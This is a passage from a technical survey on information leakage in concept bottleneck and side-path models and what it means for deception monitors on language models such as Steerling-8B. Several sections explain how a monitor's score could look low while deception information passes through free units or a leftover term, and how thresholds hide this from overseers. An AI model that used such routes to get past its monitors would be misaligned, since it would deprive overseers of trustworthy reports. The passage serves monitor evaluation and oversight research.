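These experiments detect leakage by using tasks where the honest accuracy is known in advance. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, defined two measures for bottlenecks in general. Let c_i be the true label of concept i, ĉ_i its score, and y the correct output. The concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y))

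This is the extra information that the score gives about the output, compared with the label, as a share of the output's entropy. In the parity experiment, the labels never vary, so I(c_i;y) is zero and everything a score reveals about parity counts as leakage. If a score is less informative than its label, the measure is zero, since this indicates that the network learned the concept badly. The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

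ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

Averaging each measure over concepts or pairs gives one number per model. Both measures use single scores or pairs of scores, so they would miss an XOR code.

Parisini and colleagues applied them to three synthetic datasets with three to six concepts each, the bird photographs, and 6,498 images of skin lesions with 18 labelled visual features. Ordinary accuracy was a poor measure of leakage. Two models of simple three-dimensional scenes, trained with λ at 0.1 and 0.01, both predicted the concepts and the output with an accuracy of 1.000. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concept labels, the first model's accuracy did not change, but the second's fell to about 33%. Its output network had learned to use information in the scores that the correct labels did not contain.

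Raising λ reduced leakage in the soft bottlenecks, but only to a minimum above zero. Setting λ to 10 or more could worsen results. On one synthetic dataset, only three of five training runs then exceeded 90% task accuracy, and on another, leakage rose again.

The researchers separated four causes. Weak concept supervision is one, and the others can persist when supervision is strong:

- The scores can be richer than the labels. Models that passed on logits, the unbounded numbers from which probabilities are computed, leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ helped them less.
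- The concept list can be incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- The output network can be too simple for the task. If the output depends on combinations of concepts and f can only add them up, g tends to do some of the combining and pass on the result inside the scores. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The concepts-task score tracked the damage from inserting true labels, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 across the datasets. But a low score is not reassuring by itself, because there is no reason to expect leakage when the output does not depend on the concept scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average concepts-task leakage of 0.052 and interconcept leakage of 0.012 in an ordinary bottleneck. The lowest values in its comparison, 0.002 and 0.000, came from a model that predicts the output from the image and not from its concepts.

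### What a threshold hides from a monitor

An accurate concept score can also contain information unrelated to the concept or the task. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. They trained bottlenecks on synthetic images and measured how much the concept representations revealed about properties outside the concept list, beyond what the true labels revealed. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, but in one dataset the representations still removed 28% of the uncertainty about a task-relevant property and 7% of the uncertainty about an irrelevant one. In another dataset, they removed 21% of the uncertainty about an irrelevant property.

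A deception monitor could therefore be very accurate on labelled examples while its score also varies with the topic, the user's tone or the chance that somebody will check the answer. An overseer who sees only whether the score passed 0.5 would not notice. Parisini and colleagues give a small example with two concepts and an output that is "yes" if either is present. At a threshold of 0.5, a hard model and a soft one detected the first concept about equally well, but the soft model's scores for that concept also clustered by the second concept and the output.

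Rounding a score keeps surplus information only from components that read just the rounded value. Almudévar and colleagues found about as much surplus information in the unrounded representations of bottlenecks that round their scores before the output network as in those of bottlenecks that don't. The output network in a rounding bottleneck never receives this surplus. In a monitored language model, the overseer receives the rounded value, but the later layers receive the activation from which the monitor computed it. For example, deception scores of 0.03 and 0.08 are both below the alarm threshold, but a later layer could use the difference between them to determine whether the tests had failed.

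None of these experiments shows a language model using a monitor's score in this way. The models were small, and most had an output network that could use only the scores. Fitting a probe to a finished model also gives the model no reward for encoding extra information along the probe's direction. However, the parity experiment shows that extra information can be present without such a reward, and a linear probe's projection is unbounded, like the logits that leaked most. Operators should store the raw scores as well as the alarms, because they would need the scores to look for this information.

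### What hard concepts fix and what they cost

If the output network itself receives rounded scores, each concept can pass on at most one bit, which stops the leaks described so far that depend on small differences between scores. In Lockhart and colleagues' version of the parity experiment, accuracy fell from 67% with soft scores to 50% with hard ones. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage of either kind in independently trained hard bottlenecks.

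Rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one output class consists entirely of points whose concept is impossible to determine. Soft scores can represent this uncertainty, and they gave an accuracy of nearly 100%, against 52% for hard scores. As a compromise, they ran the concept network many times with random units switched off, rounded each answer, and averaged the results. This raised accuracy to 95% while leaving the parity task at chance. But the average is again a graded number that could carry extra information, and they tested it only with a concept network that was not trained to encode any.

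Rounding the concepts can sharply reduce accuracy when they do not determine the output. On the synthetic images where Almudévar and colleagues measured the 28% surplus, an ordinary soft bottleneck identified the object's shape 99.9% of the time, while one with rounded concepts did so 24% of the time.

Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy without the leakage. One of the two causes they identified for the loss was missing concepts, so they added a side path of unlabelled binary units. When they trained on only some of the concepts, the side path closed the gap between hard and soft models. They also proposed a completeness score, I(y;c) / I(y;c,x), which estimates the share of the available information about the output that the concepts supply.

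The other cause is that a standard network predicts each concept separately, so it can produce impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier predictions into account each time. The table gives their results on birds with all 112 concepts. The middle column counts a prediction as correct only if every concept is right, which is much stricter than ordinary concept accuracy.

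| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the joint model almost never got the full list of concepts right, yet it classified species about as accurately as any other model. Giving the sequential and joint models true concept labels made their predictions worse, because this removed the information in the soft scores, while the hard models' predictions improved. The comparison between hard and soft models is not fully controlled, because the hard models had a larger output network and trained for more than twice as many passes through the data. The autoregressive model took roughly five times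 as long to train as the soft models on the bird data, and seven times as long on hospital records.

Hard scores can still leak information as a group. Identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits, and 112 binary concepts can carry up to 112 bits. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with 100 random planes, hard labels alone predicted parity with 78% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues found something similar when they trained a joint bottleneck on labels that annotators assigned to each bird photograph separately. The true labels identified the species 37.5% of the time at best, but the model's rounded scores did so 52% of the time. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a single annotator labelled each photograph and the model may have detected features that the annotator missed.

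*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses group leakage by replacing the learned output network with a fixed table of which concepts count towards which class. No later network can then learn to decode information hidden in the concept scores, but the class labels still influence how those scores are trained.

Almudévar and colleagues instead keep the scores continuous and penalise I(Z_j;X | C_j), the information about the input X that concept j's representation Z_j holds beyond its label C_j. In practice, the penalty pulls every representation towards a fixed value for its label. A strong penalty removed all the surplus information they could measure on the synthetic images but reduced accuracy on the shape task to 25%, about as low as rounding did. On birds, it removed only about a third of the surplus and lowered species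 accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports less leakage and higher accuracy from a related penalty. But its objective preserves information about the output, and its leakage measures, the Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores, test whether concepts reveal one another. Parisini and colleagues found that both scores are clearly non-zero even for hard models, and neither score measures concepts-task leakage. The higher accuracy may therefore still depend on information about the output that the labels do not contain.

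Espinosa Zarlenga considers some leakage benign when the concept list is incomplete. Many designers add a side path for the extra information so that it is less likely to enter the concept scores.

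## Experiments on concept models with an unsupervised side path

A model with a side path computes f(c, z), where c holds the concept scores and z is the unsupervised part. Designers hope that f will use z only for information that c lacks. The usual training objective does not favor c over z, so if both hold the same information, f can use either.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, showed that six published designs fit this form and differ mainly in what z contains. In the simplest, z is a list of numbers that a neural network takes as input alongside the scores. In another, z is a logical rule that the model generates for each input and applies to the concepts. Even in this design, the side path can make the decision alone, although the rule looks transparent because it contains only named concepts. For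 example, if five concepts are all present and the right answer is "yes", z could be "yes if all five are present", "yes if the first is present", or simply "yes", which ignores the concepts. All three rules give the same output for that input.

### Switching the side path off

To measure how much a model relies on z, Debot and Marra run the model in two modes. In default mode, the model computes z from the input. In bottleneck mode, they replace z with a value that does not depend on the input, such as z's average over the training data, so the predictor gets information about the input only from the concept scores. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same prediction.

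The score comes from a sample, and the paper understates the resulting uncertainty. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, on which this interval rests, says that a measured share misses the true one by ε or more with a probability of at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

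The interval is therefore about 4.3 points either way, from 55.7% to 64.3%. The bound guarantees only 10% confidence for an error of ±2 points, and 95% confidence at that error would require about 4,600 inputs.

Agreement by chance is a more serious problem when the monitored behaviour is rare. If the right output is "no" on 95% of inputs, and a model in bottleneck mode always outputs "no", its SIS can be 95% even though the concepts contribute nothing. An evaluator who cares about deception would need to compute the score only on inputs where the model deceives.

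Debot and Marra tested five models on two image collections. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models predicted three attributes (male, young and attractive) from the others, which do not fully determine them. In MNIST-Addition, the models add two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the identities of those digits, so they determine the sum. Debot and Marra rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 and prevented the output loss from changing the concept network. This kept the scores from carrying extra information, which therefore had to pass through z.

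Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS, meaning they relied on the side path. This was true even on the digits, where a model with a neural network as its predictor could have computed the sum from the concepts alone.

The proposed remedy is a penalty on the difference between the two modes' output probabilities. Raising its weight makes the model more independent of z but less accurate. With the penalty, models with neural predictors achieved high accuracy on the digits while hardly using the side path. On CelebA, the most accurate linear model scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalised model was chosen for its accuracy, so the 0.19-point difference does not show how much accuracy would be lost by ignoring z altogether. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled units in the unpenalised model and to concepts such as grey hair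 in the penalised one. Two older methods, one of which switches off the side path at random during training, raised the SIS less than the penalty did.

Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured. For models trained without the penalty, bottleneck mode usually meant replacing z with a single average value that the predictor had never encountered, whereas penalised models learned their own replacement during training. Some of the disagreement in the unpenalised models could therefore reflect an unfamiliar input rather than reliance on the side path.

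### A side path that carries nothing new

A model can need its side path even when the concept list is complete. Debot and Marra's example has two yes/no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and an output that is 1 when exactly one of them is present (their XOR). Consider a linear predictor, which outputs 1 when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is above zero. To be right in all four cases, it needs

- b < 0, when neither concept is present;
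- w₁ + b > 0, when only the first is;
- w₂ + b > 0, when only the second is;
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, when both are.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A side path makes the problem easy. One free unit can be 1 when only c₁ is present, another can be 1 when only c₂ is present, and the predictor can add the two. It can then give c₁ and c₂ zero weight, so editing them doesn't change the output. In bottleneck mode, this model gives the same answer to every input. If the four combinations of c₁ and c₂ are equally common, that answer matches the default mode half the time, so the SIS is 50%.

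The free part here holds only combinations of the concepts, whereas in the XOR case in information theory, R supplied a bit that the score lacked. Another solution still uses the concepts. If a single free unit z is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, then c₁ + c₂ − 2z is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. Both solutions are perfectly accurate, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the one that uses the concepts.

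Havasi and colleagues' completeness score is 100% for both, because the concepts contain all the information about the output. Debot and Marra point out that this score measures how much information about the output the concepts could supply, whereas the SIS measures whether the predictor gets that information from them.

The digit experiments followed the same pattern. Models that could only add up the concepts were either accurate but wholly dependent on z, or independent of z but very inaccurate. A model that chooses among learned logical rules should have been accurate without the side path, but it failed to learn suitable rules. When the researchers supplied rules from a decision tree, it became nearly perfect on both measures. Removing free capacity can also make language models worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one that keeps its leftover term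 because dropping it sharply reduced performance.

### Keeping concepts out of the free part

The SIS penalty discourages every use of the side path. Other methods let the predictor use z freely but try to keep concept information out of it. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) compared three of them.

- Decorrelation penalises the squared covariance between concepts and free units. As printed, the formula skips pairs with the same index, so it would not penalise a copy of the third concept in the third free unit.
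- Iterative normalization repeatedly transforms the combined list of concepts and free units until its entries are roughly uncorrelated.
- The mutual-information penalty uses an auxiliary network that learns to predict the free part from the concepts. The penalty is high if this network predicts the free part better from the matching concepts than from those of other inputs.

Decorrelation and normalization remove only linear relationships. If one free unit is a random bit and a second is the XOR of that bit with a concept, neither correlates with the concept, but together they determine it. The mutual-information penalty can detect this if the auxiliary network can learn the relationship.

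The researchers then edited the trained models in three ways. They replaced the concept scores with the true labels, replaced them with the scores of another randomly chosen image, or kept them and replaced the free part with random content. The table shows how often the models identified the bird species correctly when the concept list determines the species.

| Side path | No edit | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random free part |
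|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Decorrelated | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Iterative normalization | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The model with a plain side path did almost as well with another bird's concepts as with its own, and it was nearly always wrong once its free part was random. The model without a side path shows that the concept scores contained enough information to identify most of the birds, yet the model with the side path relied almost entirely on its free part. The 75% is more striking because mixing one image's concepts with another's free part creates combinations that the model never saw in training, and this hardly reduced its accuracy.

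This comes close to the bypass that an operator fears, because the output is still right when the concept channel describes the wrong bird. But the researchers inserted the wrong scores themselves. In normal operation the scores stayed accurate, because the output loss could not change the concept network. The experiment therefore shows that the output can be right without accurate concept scores. A bypass also requires the scores to be wrong without intervention on the inputs that matter, and nothing in this setup pushed them toward error.

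The group's other image task shows the clearest separation between the concepts and the side path. The model sorted images into 100 classes of everyday objects, and its only supervised concept was which of 20 broader categories the object belonged to. Each category contains five classes, so even a perfect category label allows just 20% accuracy. Adding a plain side path raised accuracy to 60%, and it was still 59% when the model was given wrong categories, so the model had almost stopped using them. With the mutual-information penalty, accuracy was also 60%, but it fell to 8% with wrong categories. True categories raised it to 83%, compared with 72% for the plain side path.

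On the other datasets, the penalty lowered accuracy from 79% to 76% on the birds in the table, from 76% to 73% on birds with noisier labels, and from 72% to 67% on knee x-rays. A later journal version, *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026), reports that separation by mutual information restored reliance on the concepts across five datasets without a loss of accuracy. Given the drops in the 2023 results, this seems worth checking for each new task.

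Measuring the overlap between c and z cannot reliably replace editing them. On the 100-class task, linear correlation explained at most 19% of the variation in how well models responded to true concepts. Estimated mutual information explained 88% of that variation when the side path had eight units, but only 5% when it had two.

Debot and Marra object that separation is not sufficient for predictions that rest on the concepts alone, because z can still carry task information unrelated to any concept. It is also not necessary, because a predictor may ignore z whatever it contains. Separation can even do harm when z is used to select a suitable rule, because z then has to contain some information about the concepts, and removing it would make the selection random.

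The first objection matters less to someone who monitors a single concept. A deception monitor can tolerate a side path that carries information about grammar and geography, as long as information about deception does not bypass the score. The SIS is too broad for this purpose because it counts every use of z. A separation penalty is a better fit, but it can still miss a bypass. The error flag from the earlier information-theoretic example is independent of both the score and the concept, so even a perfect mutual-information penalty would leave it in place.

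### Corrections that reach the free part

When a user corrects a concept score in most of these models, z stays as it was and may still reflect the old value. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model in which the correction carries over. For each input, the model predicts a mean for every concept and free unit, along with a covariance matrix that describes how their uncertainties are related. Together these define a joint Gaussian distribution over logits. If a user sets the concept logits to c*, the mean of the free part moves to

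μ_z + Σ_zc Σ_cc⁻¹ (c* − μ_c)

where μ_c and μ_z are the predicted means, Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts, and Σ_zc is the covariance between free units and concepts.

Suppose one concept and one free unit each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The model gives the concept a logit of −2 (a probability of 0.12) and the free unit a logit of −1 (0.27). A user who knows that the concept is present raises its probability to 0.95, a logit of about 2.94. The free unit's mean logit then rises by 0.8 × 4.94 to about 2.96, a probability of 0.95. With a covariance of zero, the free unit's probability would have stayed at 0.27.

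The added capacity improved accuracy. On birds, with 22 of the 112 concepts, a model with 20 free units identified the species correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without them. On a set of 50 animal classes with only nine concepts, accuracy was 91.8% with free units and 68.4% without. A linear classifier given the true labels for those nine concepts reached 76.2%, so the free units must have supplied information that the labels lack.

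Marcou and colleagues also increased the side path from 20 to 500 units as a stress test. The model had responded to concept corrections with 20 units, but with 500 its accuracy barely changed as they corrected more concepts. Adding a training loss that rewards correct outputs when the true concepts are supplied restored a strong response at both sizes. The concept scores were about equally accurate in all of these models, so again their accuracy did not show whether a model would respond to corrections.

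The mechanism can leave a free unit unchanged when a related concept is corrected, which matters for control. This happens when the two vary together across inputs because their predicted means do, but their covariance for any single input is close to zero. The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of variables, so for the roughly 33,000 supervised concepts in Steerling-8B it would have more than a billion entries.

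### The case for benign leakage

The extra loss comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, who argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. On this view, leakage is benign when it meets two conditions. Let C be the true concepts, and let Ĉ_i, the model's representation of concept i, consist of C̄_i, the part that an edit changes, and R_i, the rest.

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C). The free part holds whatever the input X reveals about the output Y beyond the concepts.
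- Localization: I(Y;C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;C_i | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. The editable part adds as much about the output to the rest of the representation as the true label adds to the other labels.

The localization condition excludes many hidden copies. If R_i contained a full copy of concept i, the editable part would add nothing and the left side would be zero, while the right side would be positive for any concept that matters to the output. But if a concept adds no information about Y once the others are known, both sides are zero and the condition permits any number of copies. This would apply to a monitored concept with little bearing on the training task.

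The training loss targets sufficiency. It gives the predictor the true concepts together with the model's own free part and penalises wrong outputs. If the predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y;R | C)

The data determine H(Y | C), so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R | C), which sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that an edit affects only the editable part of each concept.

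Localization has no loss of its own, because estimating it directly is probably intractable. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to arise because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first, and reading a concept from where training supplies it should be simpler than encoding it again in z. This is plausible, but the loss itself neither rewards nor penalizes copies, since a predictor that already has the true concepts gains nothing from another one. Training also includes the ordinary output loss, which uses predicted scores. This loss rewards z for compensating on inputs where a score is wrong, which are the inputs on which a monitor would fail.

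The main test again uses the bird models with 22 concepts, where 500 free units and the extra loss had raised accuracy by about 26 points over a strict bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' linear output layers to see whether they used the concepts in the same way. For each species, he counted how many of the five largest weights in each model belonged to the same concepts. The average was 4.31 out of 5, close to the 4.45 for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.01.

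This is good evidence that the loss changes what the predictor learns from the concepts, but weaker evidence about how much it relies on the free units, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. If five concepts had weights of 1 and every free unit had a weight of 0.05, the top five would be identical to a strict bottleneck's, but the free units' weights would total 25 and the concepts' 5. The gap in accuracy implies that the model with free units was right and the strict bottleneck wrong on at least a quarter of images. Running the model in Debot and Marra's bottleneck mode would measure its reliance on z directly.

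The extra loss also made corrections more effective on four further tasks, including one with 717 scene classes. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as legitimate the safety concerns that leakage may make corrections fail on unfamiliar inputs and may help a model exploit spurious patterns. He treats spurious patterns as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to refute either concern. Both concerns are central for the operator of a monitor, who has to trust its scores on unlabelled inputs.

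He also argues that a strict bottleneck with missing concepts offers only a partial explanation, so a model with a side path is no worse in this respect. That is true of explanations of the task, but the rounded scores in a strict bottleneck fully explain why the model gave a particular output, because the output depends on nothing else. Adding a side path removes that complete explanation, and for a monitor this loss is larger than one would judge from the accuracy figures.

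### Which edits test a monitor

Much of the evidence that leakage is benign consists of curves showing that accuracy rises as users supply correct concepts. Such a curve is little evidence that a monitor stays informative. In Zabounidis and colleagues' bird experiment, the model with a plain side path rose from 79% to 93% accuracy when given the true concepts, but still scored 75% when given another bird's concepts. A likely reason is that correct concepts help when the side path leaves several species plausible, but have little influence when it strongly favors one. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that improvement from correcting concepts is not enough to establish that a model depends on them.

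A channel can work well for controlling a network even when it is mediocre at reporting the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, picked 22 of its internal units, and trained it with the extra loss but without any term that rewarded those units for predicting the concepts. The network learned to respond properly when he set the units to the true concept values. Without these edits, the units predicted their concepts with an average AUROC of 80.8%, against 93.7% for the model trained on concept labels. An edit overwrites the score, so testing edits doesn't show whether the original score was right, and a monitor relies on that original score.

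The opposite edit is more informative. An evaluator could collect inputs on which the behaviour occurs, hold the concept's score low, leave the free part alone, and count how often the behaviour still occurs. If the behaviour still occurs, the free part can sustain it without the score. If it stops every time and the model's other outputs remain normal, the free part was not enough on those inputs. The test would also reveal any real bypass among them, because the score would already be low, so the edit would change almost nothing and the behaviour would continue. Zabounidis and colleagues came closest to this test when they swapped concepts, but they replaced all the concepts at once and measured overall accuracy. The test covers only the inputs the evaluator thought to collect.

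A model that carries corrections over to the free part can pass this test too easily. In Marcou and colleagues' design, the free part also changes when the evaluator lowers the score, and the behaviour may stop for that reason. In a real bypass, the score would be low while the free part kept its content. The evaluator would have to switch off the carry-over before using the result to judge the monitor.

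## Language models trained with supervised and unsupervised concept channels

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, combines labelled concept channels with a side path, as the image models above do. It is a diffusion model, so it writes by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always producing the next token from left to right. Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer, which turns the final activation into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

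*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the module makes up only about 4% of the parameters. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

### Labels taken from text

Guide Labs found no existing concept list large enough, so it built one. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages of very roughly 150 to 250 tokens each. The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, merged near-duplicates, and added short fixed lists for other kinds of label. It then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus. The final list has 33,732 labels: about 33,606 topics, 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment.

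The labels are noisy. On new chunks, a language-model judge rated their relevance at 2.94 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5. In a separate study, nine people saw only the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts, and in 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept.

For a deception monitor, the source of the labels matters more than their noise. The labelling model sees a chunk of text but not the activations of the model that will later learn from it. It can mark a passage about fraud, but a false report that every test passed may read exactly like a true one. A channel trained on such labels would learn to detect text about deception. The FAR.AI probes described earlier were instead trained on labels that recorded whether the model believed its own statement.

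### Three parts that add up to the original

For each token, the module takes the final activation h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 labelled concepts, which Guide Labs calls known. It does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and take shape during training. Every concept also has an embedding, a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. Let k be the sum of the known embeddings, each multiplied by its score, and let u be the same sum for the discovered ones. The leftover term is whatever remains:

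ε = h − k − u

The output layer receives k + u + ε. Because this layer is linear, the logit for any token y splits exactly into three contributions:

logit(y) = W_y·k + W_y·u + W_y·ε

where W_y is the output layer's weight vector for y. The first two contributions split further into one number per concept, so a user can rank the concepts that raised or lowered the logit.

A separate embedding for every discovered concept would require about 414 million parameters. Guide Labs instead builds all the embeddings from 256 shared vectors, which takes about 27 million. As a result, u can vary only within a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation. If part of the activation lies outside that subspace and the known concepts do not explain it, it goes into the leftover term.

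Substituting the definition of ε into the sum shows how little the split restricts:

k + u + (h − k − u) = h

The output layer receives exactly the activation it would have received without the module. Even if every concept score were wrong, the model would assign the same probabilities to its next words, because the leftover term ε would absorb the difference. The module therefore makes each concept's contribution visible but does not limit what information reaches the output layer. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". That description would fit a version without ε, provided that the discovered concepts count as interpretable.

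The same identity affects edits. If a user lowers a known score and the software then recomputes the leftover term ε, ε grows by exactly the amount the user removed, and the output stays the same. An edit works only if ε keeps its earlier value, in which case the logit changes by exactly the amount the split predicts.

A bypass is easy to construct in theory. The module reads a concept with one set of weights and writes it back with another, the concept's embedding. Suppose the activation contains the full embedding K of a deception concept, but the reading weights give it a score of only 0.03. The known part then contains 0.03K, and the other 0.97K is somewhere in u and ε. The parts still sum exactly to the activation, so every logit is the same as it would be with a score of 1. An overseer who looks at the known scores sees nothing unusual.

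### Training the model to use its concepts

Since the structure does not make the model rely on its concepts, the training has to. Guide Labs adds up four losses with equal weights:

- The language-modeling loss penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known scores with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains u to match h − k*, where k* is the known part computed from the true labels. A good match leaves little for the leftover term.
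- The independence loss penalises covariance between k and u.

The last two losses update only the part of the module that computes the discovered concepts.

A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. The concept loss therefore combines the scores p_t at the chunk's masked tokens into a single chunk score:

1 − Π(1 − p_t)

If the scores were independent probabilities, the chunk score would be the chance that the concept appears at least once. With 150 masked tokens and a score of 0.02 at each, the chunk score is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 0.95. A detector can therefore nearly satisfy the training objective without scoring any token above 0.02, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 per token would never respond to it. An operator would have to combine the scores over a chunk, as the training did. Even that might fail in the final model, which keeps only the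 32 highest known scores at each token and could discard a weak one.

The reconstruction loss depends on the labels being right. If the labelling model misses a concept, k* omits it, and the loss then trains the discovered concepts to represent it, so the information can end up in u without a label.

During pretraining, Guide Labs also used teacher forcing, replacing k with k* before the output layer, always at first and half the time later. This makes the output layer less likely to depend on extra information in the known scores, which is the leakage seen in concept bottlenecks. The team similarly replaced u with h − k*.

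The last measure is dropout on the leftover term, ε, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. The rate was 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training, a shorter second stage. Dropout is more important than these rates suggest because, when all three parts are present and gradients flow through all of them, raising a known score lowers ε by the same amount and leaves the language-modeling loss unchanged. That loss can train the model to use its concepts only if something, such as dropout, interrupts this cancellation.

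### Three ablations

Guide Labs tested its design choices on a version with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. It measured ability partly with HellaSwag, a benchmark where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations. It also measured concept contribution, which is the share of a logit's size that comes from k and u, and known concept alignment. For the latter, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's label matches the tokens that the concept's embedding promotes.

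| Setting | Measure | As adopted | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover term kept, or removed | HellaSwag accuracy | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Discovered embeddings of rank 256, or unrestricted | Concept contribution | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| True labels supplied at least half the time, or eventually never | Known concept alignment | 3.7 | 2.6 |

These values are approximate. Random guessing on HellaSwag scores 0.25, so removing the leftover term cut the model's margin over chance from about 11 points to 6. The concept contribution became 1.0 only because no other term remained. The test also combined two restrictions, because u was still limited to 256 dimensions. Without that limit, the discovered concepts might have recovered part of the loss, but the model would have had more free capacity.

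The larger model seems to depend less on its leftover term. Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the term from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the small model's result, because dropout had trained the larger model to work without part of the term, while the small model had to learn without it from the start. The benchmark result is only mildly reassuring for monitoring, because a rare concept could depend on the leftover term without affecting average accuracy on general questions.

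The second ablation shows a problem with the concept contribution measure. Unrestricted discovered embeddings raised concept contribution by about 10 points without giving the model any new labelled concepts. The change mainly moved information from the leftover term into u, which is also unlabelled.

In the third ablation, benchmark performance was about the same whether or not teacher forcing decayed to zero, so ordinary evaluations would not have shown that the embeddings no longer matched their labels well. During mid-training, Guide Labs reduced teacher forcing of the known concepts to zero, but alignment in the full model stayed at about 3.8. The true labels may therefore matter most while the embeddings are forming.

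### What the scores count

For a predicted token y, the concept contribution is

(|W_y·k| + |W_y·u|) / (|W_y·k| + |W_y·u| + |W_y·ε|)

averaged over many predictions. If known concepts supply 10% of the total, discovered ones 80% and the leftover term 10%, the result is 90%. It would also be 90% if the known and discovered shares were reversed. The announcement gives a figure of over 84% for Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs takes this as evidence that editing concepts does more than "nudging a side channel while the real work happens elsewhere". But for someone who monitors labelled concepts, u is a side channel. They would need the share of the known concepts on its own.

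Another problem is that the concept contribution uses absolute values, so it can be high even when the known and discovered parts cancel out. If the known part adds 5 to a logit, the discovered part subtracts 5, and the leftover term adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, although the final logit equals the leftover term's contribution. The measure also counts anything that raises all logits equally, which has no effect on the model's choice of token. A better measure would report how much each part adds to the difference between the logits of two candidate words, such as "passed" and "failed", keeping the signs. The Sidechannel Independence Score avoids both problems by checking whether the prediction changes.

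Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is low mostly because each concept is rare. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each held-out chunk, or roughly one in 4,100 of the labels. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept that probability would have a loss of about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002, so the reported loss is weak evidence of detection. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports for known concepts is much better evidence, but it averages over tens of thousands of ordinary topics and does not give a miss rate for any one of them.

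Guide Labs also trained a series of smaller models and found that concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and alignment all improved with more computing power. It concluded that, by these measures, models become easier to understand as they grow. However, growing reliance on u would also improve concept contribution, so that trend does not show that more of the output comes from labelled concepts.

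### A copy with zero covariance

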